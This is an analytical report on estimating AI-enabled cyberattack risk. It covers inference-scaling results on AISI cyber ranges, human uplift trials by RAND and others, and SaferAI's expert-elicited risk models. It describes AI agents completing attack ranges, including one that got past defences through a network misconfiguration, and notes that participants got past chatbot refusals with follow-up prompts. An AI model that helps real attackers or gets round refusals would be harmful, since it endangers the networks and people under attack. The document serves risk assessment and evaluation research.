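AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that the success rate on its tasks rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles. AI models released from around November 2025 onward gained the most from large budgets. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In AISI's example, an AI model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million.

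A straight line can't continue for ever, since it would pass 100%. One simple alternative is to add the budget to the log-odds:

log-odds of success = a(θ − b) + γ log(budget / reference budget)

With natural logarithms, AISI's example implies a γ of about 0.65. The formula then gives a 13% chance of success at 10 million tokens. The analyst could estimate γ from runs at several token budgets and use the formula with the budget that each kind of attacker could afford.

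AISI's time-horizon budget of 2.5 million tokens is very small by that standard. A range attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so 2.5 million tokens would cost roughly $2 at the same rate. A criminal gang seeking a ransom would surely spend more on one attempt. The same 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker may be able to afford more attempts with a weaker model.

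Whether one long attempt is better than many short ones depends on why the short ones fail. In AISI's example, 50 million tokens would allow either one attempt with a 30% chance of success or 25 attempts with a 5% chance each. If the short attempts were independent, they would be the better choice, because at least one would succeed 72% of the time. But METR's repeated runs of a task mostly all succeeded or all failed, and if the same is true of AISI's tasks, 25 short attempts would do little better than one. The tasks that needed more than 10 million tokens suggest that it is at least partly true, so the tree should not treat a large budget as many independent tries.

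### A harder range, and the missing defenders

"The Last Ones" is easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and an AI model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. Its designers also built in a route to the goal.

AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes results on the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no planted attack route. GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed it in 11 and that an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

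So the newest range was saturated by the time AISI published the first results. Twelve successes in 12 attempts suggest a true rate of at least 78% under the same conditions, which is useful for a tree but much less useful for fitting a curve. One AI model scored zero and two scored 100%, so the difficulty could lie anywhere between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the ability scale, and the slope could take almost any value above a certain steepness.

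Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that a network configuration mistake also let the AI models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the outside. The result is therefore a probability for a shorter attack than the one AISI designed. A tree drawn from the design would have included a branch that the attackers did not need.

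Zero Energy did have automatic protection on its machines, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to alerts. Some ranges in *AgentCyberRange* go a little further, with decoy machines and other defences. The AI models sometimes got past these defences, but they also set off decoys and left warning signs. A defender could have used those signs to stop an attack that succeeded on the range.

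The length of an attack then matters. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours for a typical attempt on Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours. Suppose, for illustration, that a defender had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder in each hour. An attack of 15.4 hours would finish without being stopped 45% of the time, and one of 42.6 hours only 11% of the time. Two AI models with the same perfect record on the undefended range would then differ fourfold in their chance of success. To estimate that chance for a defended network, an analyst needs to know how long each attempt took and how much of its activity a defender could have seen.

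## RAND's trials: estimating how much AI raises a human attacker's success

In AISI's cyber tests the AI model works alone, but in many steps of a risk tree a person does the work with a model's help. We can't infer that person's chance of success from the model's own success rate. Researchers estimate how much the model helps through human uplift studies, which Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe as measuring AI's effect on human performance relative to a status quo, typically in a randomised trial. Without a trial, analysts have to ask experts, as Murray and colleagues did for cyberattacks.

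### One effect, many uplifts

IRT can describe a person with AI access by adding one term to the one-parameter formula:

log-odds of success = h + δ − b

Here h is the person's skill, b is the difficulty of the step, and δ is the effect of access to AI, which is zero for someone without it. The same δ produces very different uplifts depending on how likely the person was to succeed without AI.

| Success without AI | Success with δ = 0.5 | Success with δ = 1.4 |
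|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 8% | 18% |
| 50% | 62% | 80% |
| 90% | 94% | 97% |

Uplift is greatest in percentage points for people who had a middling chance of success without AI, but greatest as a ratio for people who had almost none. An analyst who applies a trial's "3 percentage points" or "1.6 times" to attackers with a different baseline will therefore get the wrong answer, even if δ is the same for everyone.

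In a hacking contest, teams with AI agents solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. A single δ of 1.4 would produce both ratios if the human-only teams solved about 8% of the challenges overall and 46% at the top, so the smaller ratio does not necessarily mean that AI helped the best teams less. The teams also chose whether to use AI, so AI may not account for all of the difference between the two groups.

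### When the effect depends on the AI model and the person

A constant δ is only a starting point. A better AI model should help more, and a novice may gain more or less than an expert. The simplest extension makes δ a straight-line function of both:

δ = δ₀ + cθ − dh

The AI model's ability is θ, as before, and c is the extra help from each unit of θ. The number d measures how much AI evens out differences in skill. If d = 0, everyone gains the same amount on the log-odds scale. If d = 1, the person's skill cancels out of the formula, so a novice and an expert with the same AI model have the same chance of success.

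To estimate d, researchers need participants with a wide range of skill, and they must measure that skill without AI before the trial. They also need many more participants than they would to estimate the overall effect. If a trial splits its participants into two equal skill groups, the difference between the two groups' effects has four times the variance of the overall effect, so estimating it as precisely takes about four times as many people.

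The data for c are even harder to get. Researchers would have to test several AI models alone to find each one's θ, then assign the models to participants at random. If participants pick their own AI model, the better users may pick the better models. With only two AI models, researchers couldn't tell whether the relationship is a straight line.

Riedl and Weidmann (2025) came closest to this design in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, but they used reasoning questions rather than attacks. They fitted a Bayesian IRT model to results from 667 people with and without AI. They report that GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B by 23, so a large gap in ability between the AI models made a fairly small difference to users' performance. The people with the lowest ability gained the most.

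They also found that skill at using AI is a separate trait from skill at solving problems alone. The equation therefore needs a δ for each person, and a simulation should draw both δ and h for each attacker. In a later discussion of the same study, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) reports that letting a user's gain vary with the difficulty of the question did not improve predictions, which supports the additive form.

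### RAND's randomised trial

The best public trial for cyberattacks comes from RAND, a non-profit research institute that AISI commissioned to study attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, half of whom were given access to AI. They used the models, which included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as chatbots. Participants had eight hours to work on the challenges.

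The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software weaknesses. They formed three attack chains, each a sequence of questions leading to a complete attack. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues describe their whole-chain completion estimates as generally not statistically significant.

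A rough calculation shows why. If novices made up half of the participants, each arm had about 39 of them, and the difference between two groups of that size has a 95% margin of error of about 20 points. The true uplift for novices could be anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 40 points. The 13-point gap between novices and technical participants is even less certain, with a margin of around 30 points.

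Even a real gap of 13 points would not show that novices gain more as measured by d. Suppose 40% of novices and 90% of technical participants could complete the chain without AI. A δ of about 0.74 for everyone would raise these rates to 58% and 95%, uplifts of 18 and 5 points. These baselines are invented, but an analyst should convert both uplifts to log-odds before concluding that AI narrows the skill gap.

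AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, a mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. In a risk tree, the motivation belongs partly in the estimate of how many people make a serious attempt. If AI mainly keeps people from giving up, it raises that number more than it raises the success rate of those who were already committed.

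Uplift on early steps also makes success rates on later steps hard to compare between arms. Suppose each arm has 40 people. Without AI, 10 skilled people get past the first question. With AI, 10 skilled people and 10 less skilled people do. On the second question, AI raises the success rate from 60% to 70% for skilled people and from 20% to 30% for less skilled people. Yet among those who reach that question, 60% succeed without AI and only 50% with it, because the AI arm includes less skilled people. Counting all 40 people in each arm correctly shows the improvement, with 15% passing both questions without AI and 25% with it. An analyst who needs a probability for the later step alone has to adjust for skill, using the h in the equation.

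The same caution applies to speed. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant, and both comparisons exclude those who failed.

Half of the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages to get an answer. The measured uplift already includes the effect of refusals, so multiplying it by a separate probability that the AI model agrees to help would count that effect twice.

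### Why the hard steps are almost unmeasured

Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains, with or without AI. With so few successes, we can learn very little about the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it, so the results don't show that AI provided no uplift on these chains.

If nobody in either group of 78 completes a chain, each group's true success rate could still be as high as about 4%, so the uplift can't be more than about 4 percentage points. If AI raised the true rate tenfold, from 0.2% to 2%, about 18% of trials this size would still see no success in either group, compared with 73% if AI left the rate at 0.2%. Universal failure is therefore some evidence against a tenfold effect, but far from enough to rule one out. If thousands of novices attempt the attack, a tenfold effect means ten times as many victims.

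Recruiting more participants would help, but it is expensive when the baseline success rate is low. With a baseline of 50% and a δ of 0.5, a trial needs about 33 people in each arm to estimate δ with a standard error of 0.5. With a baseline of 1%, it needs about 650. The floor for humans causes the same problem as the ceiling that AI models reached on AISI's ranges, because in both cases the results no longer visibly depend on ability.

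The problem arises only when almost nobody in either group succeeds. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, none of the 34 without AI correctly diagnosed the first case, while 85% of those with AI did. The uplift is clear, even though δ has no finite estimate when one group never succeeds.

A cheaper remedy for attack chains is to start participants at the hard steps. Evaluators could do the same with AI models on a range. Aguirre and colleagues similarly recommend focusing on bottleneck tasks, where a little uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

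### A biology trial with a hierarchical estimate

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found similarly low success rates in a different field. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted five tasks in a physical laboratory, using harmless materials. Of these, 76 had only the internet, and 77 also had AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

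Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40% and 19%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They then combined all five tasks in a Bayesian hierarchical model, which they chose from four candidates by cross-validation. The model is close to the uplift equation. Each participant has a skill, each task has a difficulty, and the effect of AI can vary between tasks around a common average. Data from tasks that many people completed can therefore inform the estimates for tasks that few completed. For a new task of the same general kind, the model gives a success rate 1.42 times as high with AI, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps at all.

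This distribution is a far more useful input for a risk tree than "no significant difference", because a simulation can draw from all of it. However, Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing the low completion rates, and five tasks give little information about how much the effect varies between tasks. An analyst should also use δ from the fit rather than the ratio, because multiplying a baseline of 80% by the ratio would give a probability of 114%.

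Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress to get around the floor effect. They divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and on 21 of those steps the completion rate was higher in the AI group. The exception was the final step of the hardest design task, so more progress on earlier steps did not always lead to more completed tasks.

AI models of the same period helped much more with computer-based work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of questions and programming tasks. AI access multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), a δ of about 1.4. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. In the laboratory trial, success on the task with the clearest benefit rose from 55% to 69%, a δ of about 0.6. The two studies differ in many ways, and ten of Zhang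 and colleagues' participants alternated between conditions instead of being randomised. Still, an analyst shouldn't use a δ from written questions for hands-on steps.

Odds ratios are also easy to misread as ratios of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues describe assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose only about 3.5-fold. At a 50% baseline, the same odds ratio would mean only a 1.6-fold rise in accuracy. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the 4.16 figure as an accuracy uplift in the same table as uplift ratios of 2.53 and 1.70 for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

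### The same challenges, eight months later

RAND published its trial in May 2026. A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported results on the same challenges for Claude Code, a scaffold that lets an AI model run commands itself. With Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the human operators did little beyond restarting processes that had hung.

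So the chains that almost no one could finish in eight hours with a chatbot had become easy for anyone able to install one program. Raising the true success rate on a hard chain from 2% to 80% would require a δ of 5.3, far above anything the 2025 trials suggest.

The AI models were newer and were also acting as agents instead of answering questions, so the results can't show how much each change contributed. A trial that gave some participants a 2026 chatbot and others a 2026 agent could separate the two effects. The comparison also has no randomised group of humans using agents. One success on each of three chains would be compatible with an average success rate as low as 37%. In at least one run, an AI model used progress that a different model had left behind on the target, so that run was not a fresh attempt.

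Even with these caveats, the 2025 uplift is not a sound estimate for 2026. The extended equation could have allowed for a higher θ, but a straight line fitted to chatbot results has no term for a change in who does the work. A person using a chatbot has to understand each suggestion, carry it out and report back, whereas a person using an agent only has to start it and keep it running. The event in the tree is then much closer to a solo event than an assisted one.

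The trial's control-group results stay useful much longer than its AI-group results. People without AI are presumably about as skilled as they were a year ago, so the control group still gives a baseline for h − b on the easiest chain and an upper limit on the harder ones. When new models appear, an analyst can keep that baseline and replace only the AI results, as Sperisen and colleagues in effect did. They add that the targets had no active defenders and that AI may be helping defenders too.

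### When a solo success rate bounds the assisted one

If an attacker can run the AI model as an agent with the same scaffold and budget as the evaluators, the model's solo success rate is a lower bound on the attacker's chance of success. The attacker can let the agent work alone and step in only if it fails. This assumes the attacker hands over the task, accepts the result and doesn't interfere.

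Suppose the AI model alone would succeed with probability A, and the person alone with probability H. Let q be the probability that the person obtains and uses a correct output when the AI model can produce one. If these are independent and wrong outputs do no harm, then:

P(assisted success) = qA + (1 − qA)H

The table uses A = 60%.

| Chance of using a correct output | Novice, H = 5% | Expert, H = 50% |
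|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62% | 80% |
| 50% | 34% | 65% |
| 20% | 16% | 56% |

A novice has to use about 96% of the AI model's correct outputs just to match it, while the expert has to use only a third. Wrong outputs that mislead people would lower all of these figures.

In practice, Zhang and colleagues' AI-assisted novices scored well below the best AI model working alone. They scored 25% to the model's 49% on a test of molecular biology, and 42% to 61% on another set of biology questions. Most participants tried to check the AI models' answers, but those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. For these tasks, the solo score would have overstated what a novice with a chatbot could do.

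The solo rate isn't a reliable upper bound either. Riedl and Rosas report that people improved with AI even on questions the AI model could not solve alone, by 0.80 on the fit's latent scale (95% interval 0.59 to 1.01). If that scale is log-odds, this would raise a 20% chance of success to 36%. The AI model may have helped with a partial answer or a useful hint, though some of the gain may come from a second look at the question. Assisted novices also scored 28% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 21% for the best AI model. This is weaker evidence that people add something of their own, because the novices could consult several AI models and search the web, and a few recognised questions that were available online.

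A chatbot can't carry out a physical step by itself, so it has no solo success rate for that step. Its score on written questions about the step measures a different event, answering correctly, and the biology trial shows that little of this ability may carry over to laboratory work.

Even for written questions, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) found in *ChatBench* that an AI model's accuracy alone did not predict the accuracy of people using it. They collected 7,336 conversations between people and AI models about 396 questions, then trained another AI model on some of them to imitate the users. The training raised the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy on held-out questions by more than 20 points. A simulated novice could cheaply give a first estimate of q for an attack step, but someone would have to check it against real novices doing that kind of work.

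## SaferAI's cyber risk models: experts translate benchmark results into step probabilities

Few attack steps have been tested in a trial like RAND's, so analysts who need a probability for every step usually ask experts. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, shows experts a benchmark result and asks how likely an attacker with that AI model would be to complete a particular step. To answer, the experts infer how able the AI model is and judge how much that ability would help in a real attack. A curve fitted to benchmark results could replace the first judgment, but not the second.

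### One malware step

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this in a two-hour online workshop in early 2025, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In their scenario, a cybercrime group sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware, gains administrator rights and steals data or money. The experts estimated the probability of only one step, successfully developing and deploying the malware. They assumed that the phishing had worked and that the group had access to the AI model's capabilities, so they did not consider whether the model would refuse to help. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated the probability of this step at 25% without AI.

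The researchers picked five of Cybench's 40 tasks to describe the AI model and ordered them by how long the fastest human team took. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task the AI model could solve. They had 15 minutes to read a description, write down an estimate, discuss it in one of two groups of experts and revise it.

Seven experts answered every question, but the researchers excluded two of them because they misread what was asked. Two other experts left halfway through and answered only for the first two tasks, so the estimates for the three harder tasks come from five people. The table shows the average of the final estimates in each group.

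| Fastest team's time on the hardest task solved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% |

The paper's summary gives 30 to 35% for the AI models of that time and 40 to 65% for a model that saturates the benchmark. But for the hardest task, the five experts' final estimates fell on either side of that second range, with two at 38%, two at 70% and one at 75%.

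Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so an AI model that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real malware development involves many connected problems, unlike an isolated benchmark task, and that few criminals know how to use an AI model effectively. Both groups had the same information about the AI model, so measuring its performance more precisely would not have resolved their disagreement. The two remaining members of Group B also gave identical final answers on the last three tasks. After a shared discussion, five experts' estimates may provide little more information than two independent estimates.

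Group A's average fell slightly from the 42-minute task to the 123-minute task. This is odd, because an AI model that can solve the harder task should be able to solve the easier one too. One expert explained that the longer task was more tedious than creative and less useful for malware. The experts were apparently judging how relevant each task was, as well as how much ability solving it implied.

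### Replacing the line with a curve

The question assumes that the AI model always solves tasks up to some level of difficulty and always fails harder ones. Experts made different assumptions about whether "can solve" meant solving a task once or consistently. In their later methodology paper, Murray and colleagues settled this by specifying that the AI model solves the hardest task more than 90% of the time and fails most of the time on anything harder. This still doesn't account for tasks that the AI model solves 60% or 80% of the time.

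An IRT curve gives a model's probability of success at each level of difficulty. Suppose we use the fastest team's solve time as the measure of difficulty, and an AI model has a 50% chance of solving a 72-minute task. On a logarithmic scale, 72 minutes is about midway between the second and third tasks. The table compares a line at 72 minutes with two curves.

| Fastest team's time | Line | Curve with slope 0.6 | Curve with slope 1.5 |
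|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 100% | 80% | 97% |
| 42 minutes | 100% | 58% | 69% |
| 123 minutes | 0% | 42% | 31% |
| 244 minutes | 0% | 32% | 14% |
| 330 minutes | 0% | 29% | 9% |

With the shallow slope, which resembles METR's for software, there is no clear hardest task that the AI model can solve. It solves even the 7-minute task less than 90% of the time, but it solves the longest more than a quarter of the time. A steeper slope probably fit the pilot's AI models better. Murray and colleagues report that when government institutes tested five of them on Cybench, each model solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks of up to 32 minutes on every attempt, but only a few of the longer ones. A single line between the tasks a model can and can't solve was therefore a fair but crude summary of its ability.

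*CWE-bench* (2026) provides a curve for more recent AI models. Its 250 security tasks focus on defence, and each agent attempted every task four times. In a one-parameter fit, three tiers of agents have a 77%, 61% and 42% chance of solving the task of median difficulty. The hardest task an agent can solve depends on the success rate required. On this curve, an agent in the top tier reaches 90% only on tasks at least one unit easier than the median, but it still has a 50% chance on tasks 1.2 units harder.

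Even with a better description of test performance, experts would still have to estimate how ability translates into success at the real step. In the uplift equation, this relationship is δ, the amount that an AI model of ability θ adds to the group's log-odds of success. Benchmark results can give a precise estimate of θ but contain no information about δ. For the hardest task, Group A's average implies a δ of 2.0 and Group B's implies a δ of 0.6.

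So someone has to judge or measure this second function. Murray and colleagues conclude that more benchmark tasks of this kind won't help, and recommend tests closer to the real step, such as uplift trials.

### Nine cyberattacks

In December 2025, SaferAI extended the method from one step to whole attacks. The nine risk models built by Murray and colleagues range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each one estimates yearly damage from four factors:

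expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(attempt succeeds) × damage per success

To break the third factor into steps, the researchers used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving between machines. They chose not to draw a detailed tree for one specific network because data at that level are sparse and one network can't represent a varied set of victims. The drawback is that each tactic becomes a single yes-or-no step. An attacker may move between machines several times, but the expert has to give one estimate that covers all of those moves.

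The baselines without AI come from case studies, security companies' statistics and expert review. In one check, the researchers gave a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. It's reassuring that the reviewer caught these gross errors, but a test with one reviewer can't show how accurate the other baselines are.

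The researchers then tied each step to one of two benchmarks. They used Cybench mainly for steps that involve cryptography or creative use of tools. For steps that involve exploiting working systems, they used BountyBench, a set of 40 real software weaknesses from companies' reward programmes. Neither benchmark tests how well an AI model can deceive people, which several of the attacks depend on. BountyBench also has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had an AI model rank its tasks in four different ways and then merged the rankings.

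Nine human experts, out of 43 approached, gave estimates for one of the nine risk models, a ransomware attack on a small firm. They followed a form of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate alone, discuss their reasons and then revise their estimates alone. Ten factors with five benchmark tasks each would require 50 estimates per person, each with a range and a rationale. To save time, the researchers left out steps that already had a baseline of at least 85%.

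### Simulated experts

Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates for the other eight risk models by answering as five invented security specialists. On the ransomware attack, which human experts also assessed, the simulated experts' step probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower chance of success for an AI model that could solve a harder task.

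Simulated experts' estimates can match people's estimates and still be inaccurate, especially when people disagree. In an earlier test, the simulated experts closely matched one of two human groups, and Murray and colleagues describe them as consistent with the more conservative experts.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) compares simulated experts' estimates with the measured success rates of AI agents on three benchmarks, BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym. Its baselines are simple averages, such as the mean success rate of all the other agents. This is a good test of the experts' first job, and an IRT fit could be compared with the experts on the same test. It does not test the second job, because the correct answers are also benchmark results.

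### From answers to a distribution

For each factor, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence that the truth lies between them. The researchers turn the answers about a probability p into a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to:

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

This distribution stays between 0 and 1 and can be skewed in either direction. The researchers treat the best guess as its peak rather than its mean, because experts tend to report the value they find most likely. The difference matters for rare events. For example, with α = 2 and β = 20, the peak is at 5% but the mean is 9%, and about 80% of the distribution lies between 2.5% and 17%.

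In each round of the Monte Carlo simulation, the program picks one expert and draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions. Suppose one expert gives each of three steps a 20% chance of success and another gives each a 60% chance. Their probabilities for the whole attack are 0.8% and 21.6%, which average about 11%. Averaging the two experts at each step before multiplying would give about 6%.

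The risk models handle dependence between steps by asking for conditional probabilities. Experts estimate each step on the assumption that the attacker has succeeded at the one before:

P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × …

As in the worked attack tree, this calculation is exact if the experts' answers are right, even though the same ability affects every step. But the experts have to raise their later estimates by the right amount to reflect the earlier successes. An expert who considers each tactic separately will give estimates that are too low, and nothing in the calculation will reveal the error.

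The risk models still leave out some dependencies. The simulation draws an expert's values for different steps separately. If the expert has overrated how well benchmark skill carries over to real networks, that error should affect every step in the same round, but the simulation lets it vary from step to step. An attack that works more often should also attract more attackers, but the models leave out this link.

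### What the nine risk models estimate

With the best AI models of October 2025, expected damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing had the largest increase. The estimates were higher still with AI models that saturate the two benchmarks. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. Murray and colleagues present these results as illustrations and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

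Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. This was partly because the simulated experts' estimates allowed for the possibility that current AI tools might mislead a skilled attacker or slow the attack down. It was also a side effect of the method, since the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's. For example, a baseline might peak at 5% and have a mean of 9%. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to 6% but puts a tight range around it, the new mean is also about 6%. The mean therefore falls by a third, even though the higher best guess implies that AI helps the attacker a little.

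The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about step probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. All four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty about total damage, so even knowing the step probabilities exactly would leave most of that uncertainty.

The experts' stated confidence did not reliably indicate whose estimates were far from the group average. The correlation between an expert's distance from that average and the width of their range was 0.38 on average, but it varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave an estimate only a third as high as the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however hard.

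### Two benchmarks and one ability

SaferAI's risk models make the probability of each step depend on a measure of capability, which is a position in a ranked list of tasks. Of the published risk models, they come closest to taking step probabilities from a fitted IRT curve, but none appears to do so.

IRT could ease two difficulties with this method. First, AI models don't all solve tasks in the same order, so one that solves the eighth task but not the sixth has no clear position in the ranking. Second, the method allows only one benchmark per factor. With two benchmarks and five levels on each, an expert would have to consider 25 combinations instead of five. If both benchmarks measured one ability well enough, the analyst could fit a single IRT model to both and ask the expert about five values of θ. Murray and colleagues list as future work this kind of latent-variable model, which would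 merge several indicators into one measure of capability.

Experts might find θ harder to interpret than a concrete task. An analyst could restate θ for them as success rates on specific tasks, for example that the AI model solves one 42-minute task 69% of the time and one 330-minute task 9% of the time.

### Thresholds instead of probabilities

AI developers often want a single capability level that they can compare with a limit. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* proposes plotting a model's success rate at each level of difficulty and finding the level where the curve crosses a set threshold, such as 10%. Irregular accepts that this loses detail, but argues that decisions often need one number.

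The hardest task an AI model is said to complete depends heavily on the success threshold. On the steeper of the two curves above, success falls to 90% at 17 minutes and to 10% at 5.2 hours. For the same model, SaferAI's definition of the hardest task suggests 17 minutes, and Irregular's example suggests 5.2 hours. A low threshold is the more cautious choice if attackers can try repeatedly. An analyst who has only one of these figures can't calculate the other without the curve's slope.

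Irregular then compares the levels with each attack's minimum requirements, and judges that the AI model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements on at least one route. This is in effect a tree with AND and OR gates but no probabilities. An AI model that just reaches the 10% threshold on each of three required steps would meet the requirements, although it would complete the attack only about once in a thousand attempts if the steps were independent.

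Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, want thresholds to be based on risk rather than capability. They reviewed the limits that AI developers have set for themselves and found that many were only weakly tied to evidence. Microsoft's framework, for example, refers to "meaningful uplift" for less skilled attackers without quantifying it. They propose a Bayesian network that estimates how likely an AI model is to push the risk past a limit. Their case study is phishing, where AI helps attackers to personalise messages but also helps defenders to block them, and the network can include both effects. The analyst updates the probabilities as new test results or incidents come in.

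Large Bayesian networks need many probabilities. For an event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, the full table has 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. An IRT-style formula would need only eleven numbers, a weight for each cause and a constant, if the causes' effects add up on the log-odds scale. The arrows in a standard Bayesian network also can't form loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

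### Objections from inside the field

In September 2026, researchers working on SaferAI's approach and on the Bayesian-network proposal published a joint list of weaknesses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and compares the two approaches.

One objection is that benchmarks are much better at showing that a capability exists than at showing how likely it is to be used or how much harm would follow. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) similarly argues that a capability test identifies a hazard but covers only part of the analysis of its frequency. Repeated runs and a fitted curve partly answer this objection because they measure how often the AI model succeeds at the test, but its success rate at the real step could still differ.

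The workshop report also criticises most current risk models for assuming that their parameters are independent. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection too. Estimating every correlation separately soon becomes impractical, since five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. IRT reduces this work if a single ability accounts for most of the correlation, because ten steps then need ten slopes instead of 45 correlations, and the analyst can estimate those slopes from test results.

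The hardest objection to answer is the lack of outcome data. The catastrophes that these risk models describe haven't happened, so nobody can compare the predictions with a historical record. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, reports rarely establish what the AI contributed, and a baseline without AI will become harder to observe as more attackers use AI. The workshop report suggests checking parts of a risk model, for example by comparing its predicted uplift for one step with the result of a randomised trial. SaferAI hopes to register such predictions before the trials start. Comparing them with the results would test the second function, at least for the steps that a trial can cover.

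### What rough estimates are good for

The workshop report responds that a risk model should help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty, and doesn't have to predict the future perfectly. SaferAI adds that explicit numbers are easier to correct than words. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, the modelers know that something in it is wrong, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is hard to refute. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* on the forum LessWrong, SaferAI's Jakub Kryś argued that an explicit structure also shows where experts disagree. He agreed that relying on just two benchmarks is probably the main current limitation, and said that SaferAI is working to add other evidence, such as results from cyber ranges.

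This reply is stronger for some decisions than for others. In the pilot, Group A put the probability of the malware step at 72% and Group B put it at 38%. If a company can afford only one of two defences, one that halves the chance that the malware step succeeds and one that cuts the chance of a later step by a quarter, the first is better whichever group is right, because the attack needs both steps and the probabilities multiply. But if a developer has promised to withhold any AI model whose expected damage exceeds a fixed limit, the difference between the groups could easily decide whether it releases the model, because Group A's estimate makes the expected damage almost twice as high as Group B's.
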